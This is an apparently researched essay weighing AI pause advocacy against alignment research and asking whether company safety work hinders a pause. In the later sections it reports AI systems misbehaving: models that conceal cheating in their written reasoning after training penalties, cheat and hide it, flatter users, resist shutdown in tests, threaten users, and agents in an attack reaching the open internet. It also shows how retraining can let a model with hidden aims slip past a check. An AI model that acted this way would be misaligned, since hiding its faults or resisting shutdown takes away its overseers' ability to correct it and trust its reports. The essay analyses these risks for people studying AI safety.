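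Much of his evidence is about how companies behave. He complains that they drop safety commitments once those become inconvenient, lobby against regulation and keep pessimists out of powerful positions. These are good reasons to doubt that a company would use a solution properly, or wait for one, but they are weaker evidence that the technical problem is hard. Dickens added in the same reply that longer timelines would give people a better chance of developing better techniques. His pessimism is about the present schedule, so a pause should make him more hopeful about the research.

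Some advocates go further. When PauseAI US appealed for money in late 2024, a donor who had just given $90,000 wrote that it seemed pretty clear that alignment and similar work would not save people "in time (if ever)". "If ever" is a much stronger claim than the rest of the sentence. If researchers only lack time, the natural response is to get them more.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, rejected this kind of pessimism in an online discussion about pausing AI. He thought it unreasonable to call technical progress on alignment hopeless, because people have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow. His examples were flight and nuclear energy, whose difficulty eminent scientists would have misjudged just a few years before they were achieved. He also denied that we know alignment is harder than building more capable AI.

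One participant asked why unexpectedly fast research should bring hope rather than dread, since capabilities could also advance faster than expected. Another pointed out that underestimating the speed of capabilities research is the worse mistake, because getting powerful AI before solving alignment could be fatal, while solving alignment early does no harm. Ngo's examples also come from problems that people eventually solved, so they show that pessimists can be wrong but not how often.

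His reply refutes the claim that research can't possibly succeed, but it doesn't show that research will succeed in time. AI is already speeding up some fields, and Yampolskiy himself said in June 2026 that it was beginning to overtake human mathematicians. That helps alignment researchers only if it helps them more than it helps capabilities researchers. Mathematicians can also check a proof once they have it, while nobody can yet check whether a superintelligence has the aims its makers intended.

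Ngo also worried about the culture of the movement. He thought people who assume that alignment is arbitrarily hard may end up opposing the most productive research available, like environmentalists who oppose nuclear power or carbon capture because it doesn't address the "real problem". He did not ask advocates to stop campaigning, and said he too would like AI development to go more slowly.

### No solution at all

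Yampolskiy's objection doesn't depend on the schedule. He spent almost a decade looking for ways to control superintelligence before concluding that there are none. (He usually says "control" where others say "alignment".) According to the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*, he has published a journal article describing 50 impossibility results. Controlling a general AI system would require explaining its decisions, predicting its behavior and verifying that it works correctly, and he argues that none of these can be done fully.

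*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing opinions about AI risk, breaks Yampolskiy's argument into premises. Permanent control would require writing the most complex software ever without bugs and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more, a standard no complex software has ever met. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, never gives complete certainty, especially about a system that can rewrite itself. Such a system could also store some of its code outside itself, where the proof would not cover it. Like Soares, Yampolskiy assumes that humanity would get no second chance, and he compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

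If all of this is right, nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but research could still make safety more likely. Suppose a superintelligence had a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophic failure would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If research cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to about 90%.

Yampolskiy can answer that any fixed yearly risk ends in disaster if people wait long enough. That is true, but if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would stay below 2%. He expects the risk to rise, because he thinks AI gets harder to predict as it gets more capable. He may be right, but that is a forecast about how AI will develop, which no proof about software in general can settle.

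The more formal version of the argument has a similar gap. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop running. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this kind of result to AI and concludes that no general method can establish whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But engineers don't have to certify arbitrary AIs. They could restrict themselves to designs they can prove things about, and the paper proposes starting with models that are certain to halt. A halting model isn't necessarily aligned, but a computer could at least work out whether it is.

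This refutes the claim that mathematics rules out aligned AI, but it helps little in practice. A proof would need an exact definition of "aligned", which nobody has, and developers train frontier models rather than designing them line by line. Yampolskiy also pointed out, in an interview for Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy*, that no human could verify a proof a billion pages long, even if someone with unlimited time could in theory.

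In that interview, recorded in June, his demand was softer than in September. He asked for a pause "contingent on someone solving control", which would become a permanent ban if control proved unsolvable. The two demands lead to different results only if he is wrong about control. In that case, the June version would let people enjoy the benefits of superintelligence, but only if somebody had kept working on control in the meantime.

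Yampolskiy has not treated alignment research as worthless. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece written before GPT-5 existed, the philosophy and neuroscience scholar Tamlyn Hunt recounts a friendly argument with him. Both believed that any solution would be probabilistic. Yampolskiy thought that working on one might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%, while Hunt guessed it would rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

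Hunt and Yampolskiy agree about the theory, but their estimates of how much alignment research adds to the chance of survival differ by a factor of ten billion. Neither offered a calculation. Someone who accepts Hunt's estimate can reasonably ignore the research, but if it adds one percentage point, as Yampolskiy estimates, it would be worth a great deal of effort.

### The case for funding advocacy

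Dickens surveyed the field in a September 2025 report commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities. He chose policy advocacy over technical research mainly because advocacy was much more neglected, a reason that has little to do with whether alignment is possible. By the report's quick estimates, work on turning safety ideas into law and policy received less than 10% as much money as research. He allowed that some areas of technical research might be underfunded, but several grantmakers were already looking for them, and he did not think he was well placed to do it better.

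He also thought neither approach was likely to prevent extinction, but he was more optimistic about policy. He argued that researchers know enough about alignment to say they are nowhere close to solving it, while it is less clear how far away good regulation is. The public favors regulation, and California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which failed only because the governor vetoed it.

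In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens backed this view with his own money, saying he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US even though he didn't expect a pause to happen. He called pause advocacy "the least-bad plan" but added, "I don't have a strong argument for why I believe this," so his ranking is best read as a considered guess.

He had tried to put numbers on the comparison in 2024. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. He was very unsure of both figures, so there was a real chance that they were close enough for one more donation to make the difference. With his inputs, advocacy came out about three times as good as research. With more pessimistic inputs, it was over 1,000 times as good, while research came out ahead if there was close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.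 He said that he had made the numbers up and had decided to fund policy before he built the model. Still, a ratio of three to one gives research a third of the value of advocacy, so it doesn't imply that research is pointless.

The argument that advocacy is neglected also weakens as advocacy grows. A Senate bill to ban superintelligence and a campaign by video creators with hundreds of millions of subscribers have both appeared since September 2025. If money and volunteers follow that attention, an additional dollar will be more likely to fund advocacy that someone else would have paid for anyway.

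PauseAI has a more specific reason to build a movement. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support, which more technical papers wouldn't have given her. A former volunteer on alignment projects makes a related case in *Explaining the Joke*, under the heading "Alignment is Downstream of Policy". The writer, who had built tools for alignment research and interviewed researchers before joining PauseAI, came to believe that volunteers were pursuing the best ideas while the large funding went to getting AI systems to align themselves. On this view, good alignment research depends on incentives that only governments can change.

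The same essay points out that advocacy can run in parallel with technical work because it draws on different skills. This limits the comparison between the two. A donor can move $40,000 from one to the other in an afternoon, but an expert on neural networks may be a poor lobbyist, and most of the people handing out flyers could not do alignment research, so they hardly face a choice between the two.

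### Cautious support at PauseAI US

PauseAI US has not adopted the view that technical work is pointless. Its appeal for funds (PauseAI US, 2024) contrasted its simple message with "tortured and confusing discussions of other solutions like alignment", which give people outside the field nothing obvious to do. This complaint is about how to reach the public, and it would hold even if alignment research were going well.

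At its 2026 conference in Washington, the group trained volunteers to lobby Congress, and its talking points included "We cautiously support some technical safety work." It also told the volunteers that it does not work with the AI companies because people inside them are too vulnerable to industry capture. An attendee who works at MIRI, writing in a personal capacity, published an enthusiastic account of the conference, and commenters argued over the word "cautiously".

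One critic remarked sarcastically that full support for technical safety work might, in the worst case, lead to someone figuring out how to build AI safely. The critic thought the group was treating progress in alignment and progress in capabilities as equal and opposite effects, when alignment matters far more. Many developers see no serious danger in AI and will continue whatever worried people do. Only an international agreement could stop them, so a cautious researcher who leaves the field doesn't bring a pause any closer. The critic concluded that people should do any work they can imagine advancing alignment, and called it insane to regard cautious support for some of that work as the moderate position.

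The attendee could only guess at the leaders' reasoning, but replied that some work presented as safety research is really capabilities research, and that some depends too heavily on companies for computing power and access to models. The attendee still supported many kinds of alignment work, though they expected most to fail. They thought that looking inside models to understand them was probably worth doing even if it sometimes helped people train smarter ones. They saw automating AI research as different because it would mostly speed up capabilities, and compared it to a cup containing mostly poison.

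The two were closer than their tone suggests. Both wanted alignment research to continue, but they disagreed about what to do when it isn't clear which effect is larger. The critic's rule is too permissive, because a company can imagine some alignment benefit from almost any improvement to its models. But the critic was right that refusing to do alignment research does not pause AI.

### A worked example

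A little algebra makes it easier to see what each side has to believe. Let p be the chance that a pause holds, g the chance of a good outcome if it does, and a the chance of a good outcome if it doesn't. The total chance of a good outcome is then pg + (1 − p)a. A small effort of any kind changes that total by approximately

(1 − p) × change in a + p × change in g + (g − a) × change in p.

The first term covers research that helps if companies keep developing AI, and the second covers research that helps if they stop. The last term is the value of making a pause more likely.

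As an illustration, suppose p = 0.1, g = 0.7 and a = 0.2, which makes the total 0.25. (The value of a happens to match Dickens's guess of an 80% chance of extinction with current techniques, if survival counts as a good outcome.) Advocacy that raised p by 0.01 would add 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to the total. Research that raised a by 0.01 would add 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Research would need to raise a by only about 0.0056 to match the advocacy.

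Research does well here because a pause is unlikely, so companies will probably keep developing AI. The balance shifts if a pause becomes more likely, as the table shows for the same values of g and a.

| Chance that a pause holds (p) | Gain from raising a by 0.01 | Gain from raising g by 0.01 | Gain from raising p by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
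| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

As a pause becomes more likely, alignment research becomes less valuable as insurance against the pause failing but more valuable as preparation for the pause ending, provided that researchers can make progress during it. A campaign that raised p from 0.1 to 0.5 would make each improvement in g five times as valuable. Successful advocacy for a pause can therefore make some alignment research more worthwhile.

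None of this shows that a donor should prefer research, because the table compares equal changes, which may not cost the same. Suppose a million dollars could raise p by 0.01 but a by only 0.001. Advocacy would then add 0.005 and research 0.0009, and Dickens would be right to fund advocacy. But if the bad outcome is the death of all eight billion people, 0.0009 is still equivalent to about seven million lives. So research can be worth a great deal even if advocacy is worth more at the margin.

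Alignment research is pointless only if its gains are zero or something cancels them out. The argument that nobody will build superintelligence shows this only if p is exactly 1 and research does nothing to improve g, which means a certain and permanent ban. A shortage of time limits how much research can raise a, but not how much it can raise g, because a pause provides that time. Only the argument that alignment is impossible makes both gains zero, and only for someone who is certain of it. Someone who was 95% sure that alignment is impossible, and thought that research would otherwise raise a by 0.01, should expect it to raise a by 0.0005, for a total gain of 0.00045. That is about an eleventh of what advocacy adds in the example, which is a good reason to choose advocacy, but the research would still have some value.

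### How research could do harm

The total could also fall, because the last term in the formula is negative if research lowers the chance of a pause. In the example, research that raised a by 0.01 would do more harm than good if it also lowered p by more than 0.018. If the research raised a by only 0.001, a fall of 0.0018 in p would be enough to cancel the benefit.

Hunt argues in an opinion piece that safety efforts enable irresponsible development by letting people believe that someone will have the solutions in time. He offers no evidence of how large this effect is, and it probably depends on who does the research and how companies use it.

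Research might even lower a, the chance of a good outcome without a pause. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post, argues this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Its four premises are that more capable companies improve their models faster, cautious companies move more slowly than reckless ones, reckless companies are more dangerous, and, without regulation, mostly cautious companies adopt new safeguards. Each new safeguard could then slow down the cautious companies and leave a reckless one in the lead.

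The post's author considers the premise that caution slows a company down perhaps the weakest of the four, and acknowledges that the leading companies currently have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. The argument works best for expensive safeguards that customers don't notice. Even a reckless company would have a reason to adopt a safeguard that was cheap or made its product more reliable. The author doesn't recommend giving up on research. The best of the post's three scenarios combines strong research with strong regulation, so that every company has to adopt what researchers find, and the author would ideally pay for more lobbying without cutting research budgets.

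Alignment research can also make a pause more likely. When Hubinger and Marks said in September that they had no adequate way to align superintelligence, people took them seriously partly because they had spent years looking for one. In the example, a warning from researchers that raised p by 0.01 would add 0.005, even if it brought nobody closer to a solution. An advocacy campaign that raised p by the same amount would add just as much.

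## Does safety research at AI companies make a pause harder to get?

Some advocates of a pause think that safety research inside AI companies does harm. This research includes alignment and related work such as monitoring agents and testing for dangerous abilities. They say it helps the companies build stronger models, makes them look responsible, and leaves the people who best understand the danger dependent on the companies for pay, models and computing power. They add that it may remove the small, visible failures that would persuade the public to demand a halt. Each claim can be true without the others. The evidence is best for the claim about dependence. The claim about visible failures, which set off a long argument in 2026, depends on several further assumptions that nobody has tested.

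### Research that also improves the product

Work done in the name of safety can speed up capabilities, an effect called spillover. This could make a pause harder to get by giving governments less time to negotiate one and making AI companies richer and better able to resist it. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, described two ways spillover can happen. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into more useful products. And a researcher at a company who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of building it.

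Joe Rogero, a researcher at MIRI, gives more specific examples in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), starting with the familiar one of reinforcement learning from human ratings. He also names scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise work they can't check by themselves. It depends on building AI systems at least as good as human researchers while alignment is still unsolved. Developers can train models to score higher on tests that researchers designed to detect dangerous abilities, and a better understanding of neural networks could help engineers make them more efficient. The effect of human ratings is well established, but Rogero doesn't estimate how much the other kinds of work have sped up AI development.

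By Dickens's figure, capabilities research receives more than 100 times as much investment as safety research, so the average effect of safety work on the speed of AI progress is probably small. If half of all safety spending advanced capabilities as efficiently as ordinary capabilities research does, progress would be about 0.5% faster, and a system that would have taken five years would arrive about nine days sooner. The worst case could be much larger than the average, because a single technique can advance capabilities far more than its budget would suggest, as training on human ratings did.

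Companies also have reason to pay for any safety research that improves their products, so much of it would happen even if worried researchers refused to do it. One researcher therefore adds less to both spillover and safety, since a replacement would have produced some of the same results.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, rejected Ellen's conclusion at the time, replying that a job at a leading AI company could be the best step for some of its readers, even if the job wasn't in safety. In the advice Ellen quoted, the group had called the distinction between capabilities and safety research "extremely fuzzy" and admitted to a poor record of predicting which research would help. It inferred that some capabilities work might reduce risk. But the same uncertainty equally supports Ellen's caution, because researchers who don't know which work will help safety can't rule out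 that theirs will mostly speed up the race.

### Looking responsible

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety work when it mainly serves capabilities or reputation. Ellen thought that a serious-looking safety program helped companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. He complained that 80,000 Hours was also improving these companies' reputations. Its job board described positions as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, and these included product engineering and IT support at AI companies. After he wrote to the group, it removed one software engineering listing and kept most of the others.

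Richard Ren and colleagues tested a related worry in a 2024 study called *Safetywashing*. They combined many language models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed it. Some followed it closely, including scores on a popular test of truthfulness, so a company could train a larger model and report the better score as progress on safety. Others did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. The study covered models that are now old. It showed that companies could mislead people in this way, but not that they had done so. It also isn't evidence of spillover, because a correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't mean that safety research made the models more capable.

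A reputation for safety can also speed up the race when it is sincerely earned. Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December 2026. He left partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic was making the world better, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). He wrote that the company believes it must have the most capable models because no other developer will take the right precautions. In his view, this belief has accelerated the race that Anthropic's founders wanted to slow and has made it harder for companies to cooperate.

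If Zarkesh is right, good safety research could make the problem worse, because each success would give staff another reason to think their company should be in front. He was describing what he saw at one company, and he did not run a safety team. But Coxon said much the same about Anthropic when he left.

On the other hand, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Whether that influence helps a pause depends on how the company uses it. In 2026 Anthropic used it both to call for an international slowdown and, through Amodei, to oppose an American pause that left out China.

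### Depending on the companies

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is most worried that company jobs keep people quiet. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (April 2025), she told safety-minded employees of frontier companies to quit. In 2016, she had thought that worried people should join OpenAI, which was still small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks they had lost that influence by the time ChatGPT had shown how valuable the product was, and that one recruit could not change a company with a thousand employees and duties to its investors.

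She thought their silence did more damage than their work. Some employees had signed confidentiality agreements. People who hoped to work at the companies, or had friends there, also held back or came to think well of them.

Some insiders have described pressures like these. In a comment on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a page of her brief posts, a former OpenAI employee wrote that the companies had "made it cool to race forward", and that money, status and peer pressure strongly affect even people who think they are immune. In another online discussion, a company researcher said that staff can say a fair amount about the risks, but that anyone who causes trouble in an interview will lose permission to give more. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made others even more careful.

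In a statement to Time, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and concentrate on doing their own work as safely as they can. Someone who feels this way might do excellent research and never ask the company to stop.

People who disagreed with Elmore pointed out that wanting a job in AI policy can make people just as cautious, and that experience at a frontier company gives a critic a better platform. Events in September 2026 support the second point. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's departure with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The newspaper made that judgment within days, and the July incidents had already alarmed Congress, but his years at OpenAI and Anthropic clearly helped him get a hearing. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported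 him while still employed at Anthropic, so being paid by an AI company doesn't keep everyone quiet, though it's impossible to know how many employees agreed and said nothing.

One commenter on Elmore's post suggested precautions for people who take such jobs anyway. They could save much of their salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave. The announcement would be especially useful because it would let outsiders notice if an employee's standards had slipped.

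Safety researchers would find it harder to become independent of the companies' models and computing power. In an online debate about whether they should leave the companies, one participant said the experiments they found most exciting would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented chips. The participant asked whether anyone else could provide $100 million worth of computing power to each of 100 research teams, or $10 billion altogether.

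Outside researchers also need the companies' cooperation. In September 2026, Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team and Joe Benton left Anthropic, where he had led the scalable oversight team. Both joined METR. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that METR has access to some of the companies' strongest internal models by agreement with them. Engels and Benton are no longer paid by a company they might want to stop, but METR still needs permission to study these models. A law giving outside researchers a right of access would make them more independent than changing employers does.

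### Hiding faults and preventing warning shots

The fourth charge is that company researchers fix the faults people can see and leave the deeper ones in place. These fixes reduce alarming incidents, so the company can keep selling the model and the public has less reason to ask for a pause. The underlying fault may then reappear in a later model that is too capable for anyone to stop. On this view, the world would be safer if more of today's models misbehaved in public, while the consequences are still survivable.

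Two companies have reported results that resemble the first step. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025, researchers penalized signs of cheating in this written reasoning, and the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

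This is good evidence that training can hide a fault from the people watching for it. But company researchers also exposed the hidden fault in both cases. OpenAI's researchers advised against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, and Google gave its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. We can't tell from either result whether the hidden behavior would have caused a public incident, or whether such an incident would have increased support for a pause. The results also have no bearing on spillover or on researchers' dependence.

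The wider argument, that AI safety researchers should stay out of frontier companies because their work makes non-lethal warning shots less likely, became prominent after the Hugging Face attack. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, noticed a surge of support for this view and replied to it on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. He said he had an obvious incentive to find the argument wrong. Some MATS mentors work at frontier companies and many of its graduates take jobs there, so if the argument was right, much of what MATS had done might have been counterproductive.

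Kidd thought the argument had some merit. He thought improved versions of current training methods would probably not be enough to align the much stronger systems he expected around 2028. But he also thought careless companies would cause warning shots anyway, and that the next one might kill people through a biological weapon or an attack on critical computer systems. He found it morally fraught to allow such harm for a greater good.

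Kidd also objected that researchers would want AI systems safe enough to help them during a pause, and that they might be stuck with the current generation if safety staff left too early. He added that a pause would need trained people, and that there would be fewer of them if newcomers stopped learning from mentors at the companies. He ended up cautiously optimistic about some kinds of company safety research, particularly if there is a coordinated slowdown.

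Several critics said Kidd had answered a weak argument. They said most people who wanted researchers to leave were thinking of spillover, safetywashing or the companies' power. Kidd accepted that his post covered only one argument. He changed the title, which had asked whether safety researchers should quit frontier labs, and added a note listing other concerns as outside the post's scope.

Others defended the warning-shot argument. One distinguished between causing deaths, which should be forbidden, and failing to prevent a few when preventing them would probably lead to many more. Another compared the choice to rescuing a serial killer who is hanging from a cliff and has a 70% chance of killing at least ten more people. If he is left there, he dies, but at least seven other lives are saved on average. That calculation relies on the odds given in the example, whereas nobody knows how likely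 a warning shot is to bring about a pause, or how many people it would kill first.

A member of OpenAI's alignment team, who admitted to being biased, was suspicious of any plan to make things worse now so that they will be better later. The researcher wrote that people who try this usually only make things worse. The researcher also said that safety staff at OpenAI did not feel powerless and that employees across the company had taken the recent warnings seriously, but didn't expect outsiders to believe this without seeing results. Someone replied that a person can refuse to shield a reckless company from the consequences of its behavior without wanting more harm. The distinction is fair, but those consequences would also affect people outside the company, as they did at Hugging Face.

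The participants also disagreed about what would have happened if safety researchers had refused to help. One critic cited Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users in 2023. The critic believed the changes between Sydney and the finished GPT-4 were superficial, and that commercial progress would have stopped if researchers had refused to keep patching such faults. Another participant expected the companies would have hired less responsible people to do the patching.

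The critic pointed to Elon Musk's xAI, which had few alignment researchers concerned with long-term risks. Its Grok chatbot once called itself "MechaHitler", and the critic thought scandals like this had kept customers away. The other participant answered that Grok had few users because it was neither the first chatbot nor the best one. The scandal did not lead to a pause, and xAI differs from its rivals in too many ways for this one example to settle the question.

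Another participant suggested why a scandal at xAI might have so little effect. If the Hugging Face attack had come from a company without a serious safety team, people would have blamed that company's carelessness. Because OpenAI had a serious team, the attack suggested that nobody knew how to prevent such behavior. If this is right, a competent safety team makes a warning shot rarer but more convincing. Someone else doubted that the public distinguishes between careful and careless companies, because the Chernobyl disaster damaged the whole nuclear industry, including operators with better safety measures.

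Some critics of company safety work argued that it has almost no effect on the number of incidents. When agents misbehave in public, companies have a stronger commercial reason to spend money on safety, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. If worried researchers prevent some incidents, companies spend less, which cancels part of the benefit. This casts doubt on whether the research adds much safety, but it also weakens the case for quitting to get more warning shots. Any extra incidents would push companies to hire replacements, and the number of incidents would fall again.

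The Hugging Face attack shows that a company with a safety team can still cause a warning shot, but not how many incidents the team prevented or whether those would have alarmed the public more. At most, the evidence shows that surface fixes sometimes hide faults. There is no comparable evidence that people would now be closer to a pause if researchers had left those faults alone.

The objection also applies to only some kinds of safety research. Several contributors favored work that makes faults easier to see, such as keeping records of AI agents' actions where the company can't delete them, or giving outsiders the access they need to assess risks. If agents attack another company, these records help investigators reconstruct what happened, so the public learns more from the incident.

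Even research that exposes faults can mislead people if developers keep retraining a model until it passes. Suppose a check for hidden aims misses one bad model in ten. A developer finds such aims and tries ten fixes, none of which works. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten bad models passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The developer could then release a model that passed and truthfully say that its safety team had found no problem with it. To avoid this, the developer would have to report every failed attempt or keep a separate check that it never used to choose between fixes.

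### Should safety researchers leave?

By late 2026, advocates of leaving included some of the field's best-known researchers. In October, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to researchers who had trained with him or on his work. He acknowledged that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but thought their safety efforts were not slowing the race enough. He asked those who put safety first to leave and invited them to join efforts like LawZero, his own nonprofit in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Bengio therefore had a stake in the question, as Kidd did on the other side. But his offer meets one practical objection to quitting, because it gives some researchers another place to do the work.

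The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a general call to quit. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticizes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that companies, countries and employees should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He too would prefer a global pause, but he wants a fallback in case governments fail to agree on one. He proposes that the companies that take alignment seriously pause together when superintelligence is close, spend their lead over everyone else on alignment research, and release a system just before their rivals catch up. This plan needs strong alignment teams at the leading companies, so Alexander thinks a mass departure would weaken it and do little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

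How useful the fallback is depends on the length of the lead. Alexander discusses leads of two and six months, but CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than one month. A month might be enough for more tests, but it is very little time to solve a problem that, according to Hubinger, Anthropic does not yet have a plan for. Relying on a lead could also encourage the race. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in his reply *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this approach works out much the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win. In both cases, people who think they are the good guys speed up so that they can be careful later.

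Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause may well fail and that a fallback matters. But he expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out would help both the pause and the fallback at the margin. Alexander's argument is strongest if every careful researcher leaves and only careless ones remain. It applies much less to one resignation, which could raise the alarm while most of the team carried on.

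A company could also change what its staff work on instead of having them resign. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that unilaterally stops training more capable models, moves people to alignment and existing products, and resumes training if nobody else follows. Safety researchers would be more useful inside such a company than outside it. Irving's plan avoids much of the risk that Alexander fears, but no leading company had adopted it by early December 2026.

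Some safety researchers stay at AI companies so that they can raise the alarm if they see something dangerous. Rogero argues that companies will probably show the most important evidence only to senior staff, that an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and that a danger obvious to an expert may not convince a politician. These are good reasons for a newcomer not to take a job just to become a whistleblower, but they are weaker reasons for a senior researcher to leave, since that person may already have access to the evidence. Benton has pointed out that the public heard about the Hugging Face attack only because the agents reached the open internet. If a similar incident stayed inside a company, outsiders might depend on an employee to report it.

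Estimates of what would happen if worried researchers quit AI companies are mostly guesses. One opponent of quitting supposed that if only some of them left, AI development would slow by 1% while awareness of the danger in the field fell by 10%. Elmore thought almost nothing would change at the companies even if all the effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers) left. She expected the benefit to come from what they could say and do outside.

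By her reasoning, a researcher who resigns quietly and is routinely replaced achieves very little. A senior researcher who publicly explains the decision to leave, as Benton did, gives people evidence they would otherwise lack. Someone whose work mostly makes models easier to sell has a stronger reason to leave than someone who preserves incident records or gives outside investigators access. Anyone who stays but wants a pause should at least be free to say publicly that they want one.

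Participants in the LessWrong debate also suggested that safety researchers bargain together, by threatening to leave or going on strike unless their company did much more to obtain a treaty. A company can replace one person fairly easily, but replacing a whole team at once would be much harder. One participant guessed that the threat would stop working within 3 to 24 months, because by then the companies would no longer need more employees.

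## Can alignment research make progress without stronger models?

Many advocates want a pause so that alignment researchers have more time. Some critics reply that the researchers could do little with that time. If people learn to align AI only by working on increasingly capable systems, a pause would deprive alignment research of the systems it needs.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this case in 2023. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, she argued, so researchers have to try a method, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She also considered alignment and capabilities almost inseparable, as in the case of training on human ratings, and doubted that alignment research could flourish while governments held capabilities back. (Her objections about unused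 hardware and relocation are separate from this one.)

As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring those conditions back, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

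*Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, an older forum post, goes further. It argues that if people stopped AI research and worked only on alignment, they would "never figure out alignment", just as nobody working on the problem in the 1990s would have focused on language models. The author was also pretty sure that no future GPT built the same way could download a 3D graphics program and make a sphere with it. AI agents now do much harder jobs, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. That mistake supports the objection to pausing. If a pause had begun when the post appeared, researchers would have gone on studying chatbots and might never have seen what agents can do.

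But the years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause that starts now. A freeze in December 2026 would leave researchers with models that write software, work in groups of hundreds and sometimes break out of their test environments. Even PauseAI's threshold, set at GPT-4's level, would stop new training but not erase the models companies have already built.

In 2026 the objection also took a more practical form. The most ambitious experiments may cost tens of millions of dollars each, and AI assistants have started to do some of the research. On this view, alignment researchers need frontier models to use as tools as well as to study.

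### A backlog of unexplained behavior

In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers already have plenty to study. Nobody can fully explain why Microsoft's Sydney threatened its users, or why some models flatter people to a harmful degree, cheat and try to hide it, or resist shutdown in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the case for building AI systems to study was somewhat stronger in 2015, but write that there is now "enough information to occupy researchers for decades".

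Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt, are guessing when they say "decades", and they also call the current way of building AI a dead end for alignment. If they are right about the dead end, researchers could spend those decades explaining today's models and still not know how to build a safe superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares think would require different tools. Their reply shows that researchers would have useful work during a pause, but not that the work would be enough.

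One recent finding came from re-examining InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons, the small units that do the network's calculations, in its last layer. Many concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the real causes in this network were design flaws, made worse by weak tools for inspecting it. Ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. He presents his wider theory as a working hypothesis. He used design ideas that engineers developed after 2014, but he did not need a bigger model to find the mistake.

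### Work that has to happen in order

Soares has another reason to value time more than stronger models. Some work is parallel, meaning that people can do it side by side, so it goes faster with more people. If one person needs 100 days to read a pile of transcripts, 100 people can read it in a day. Other work is serial, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before. A study that follows children from birth to age 20 takes 20 years however many scientists join it.

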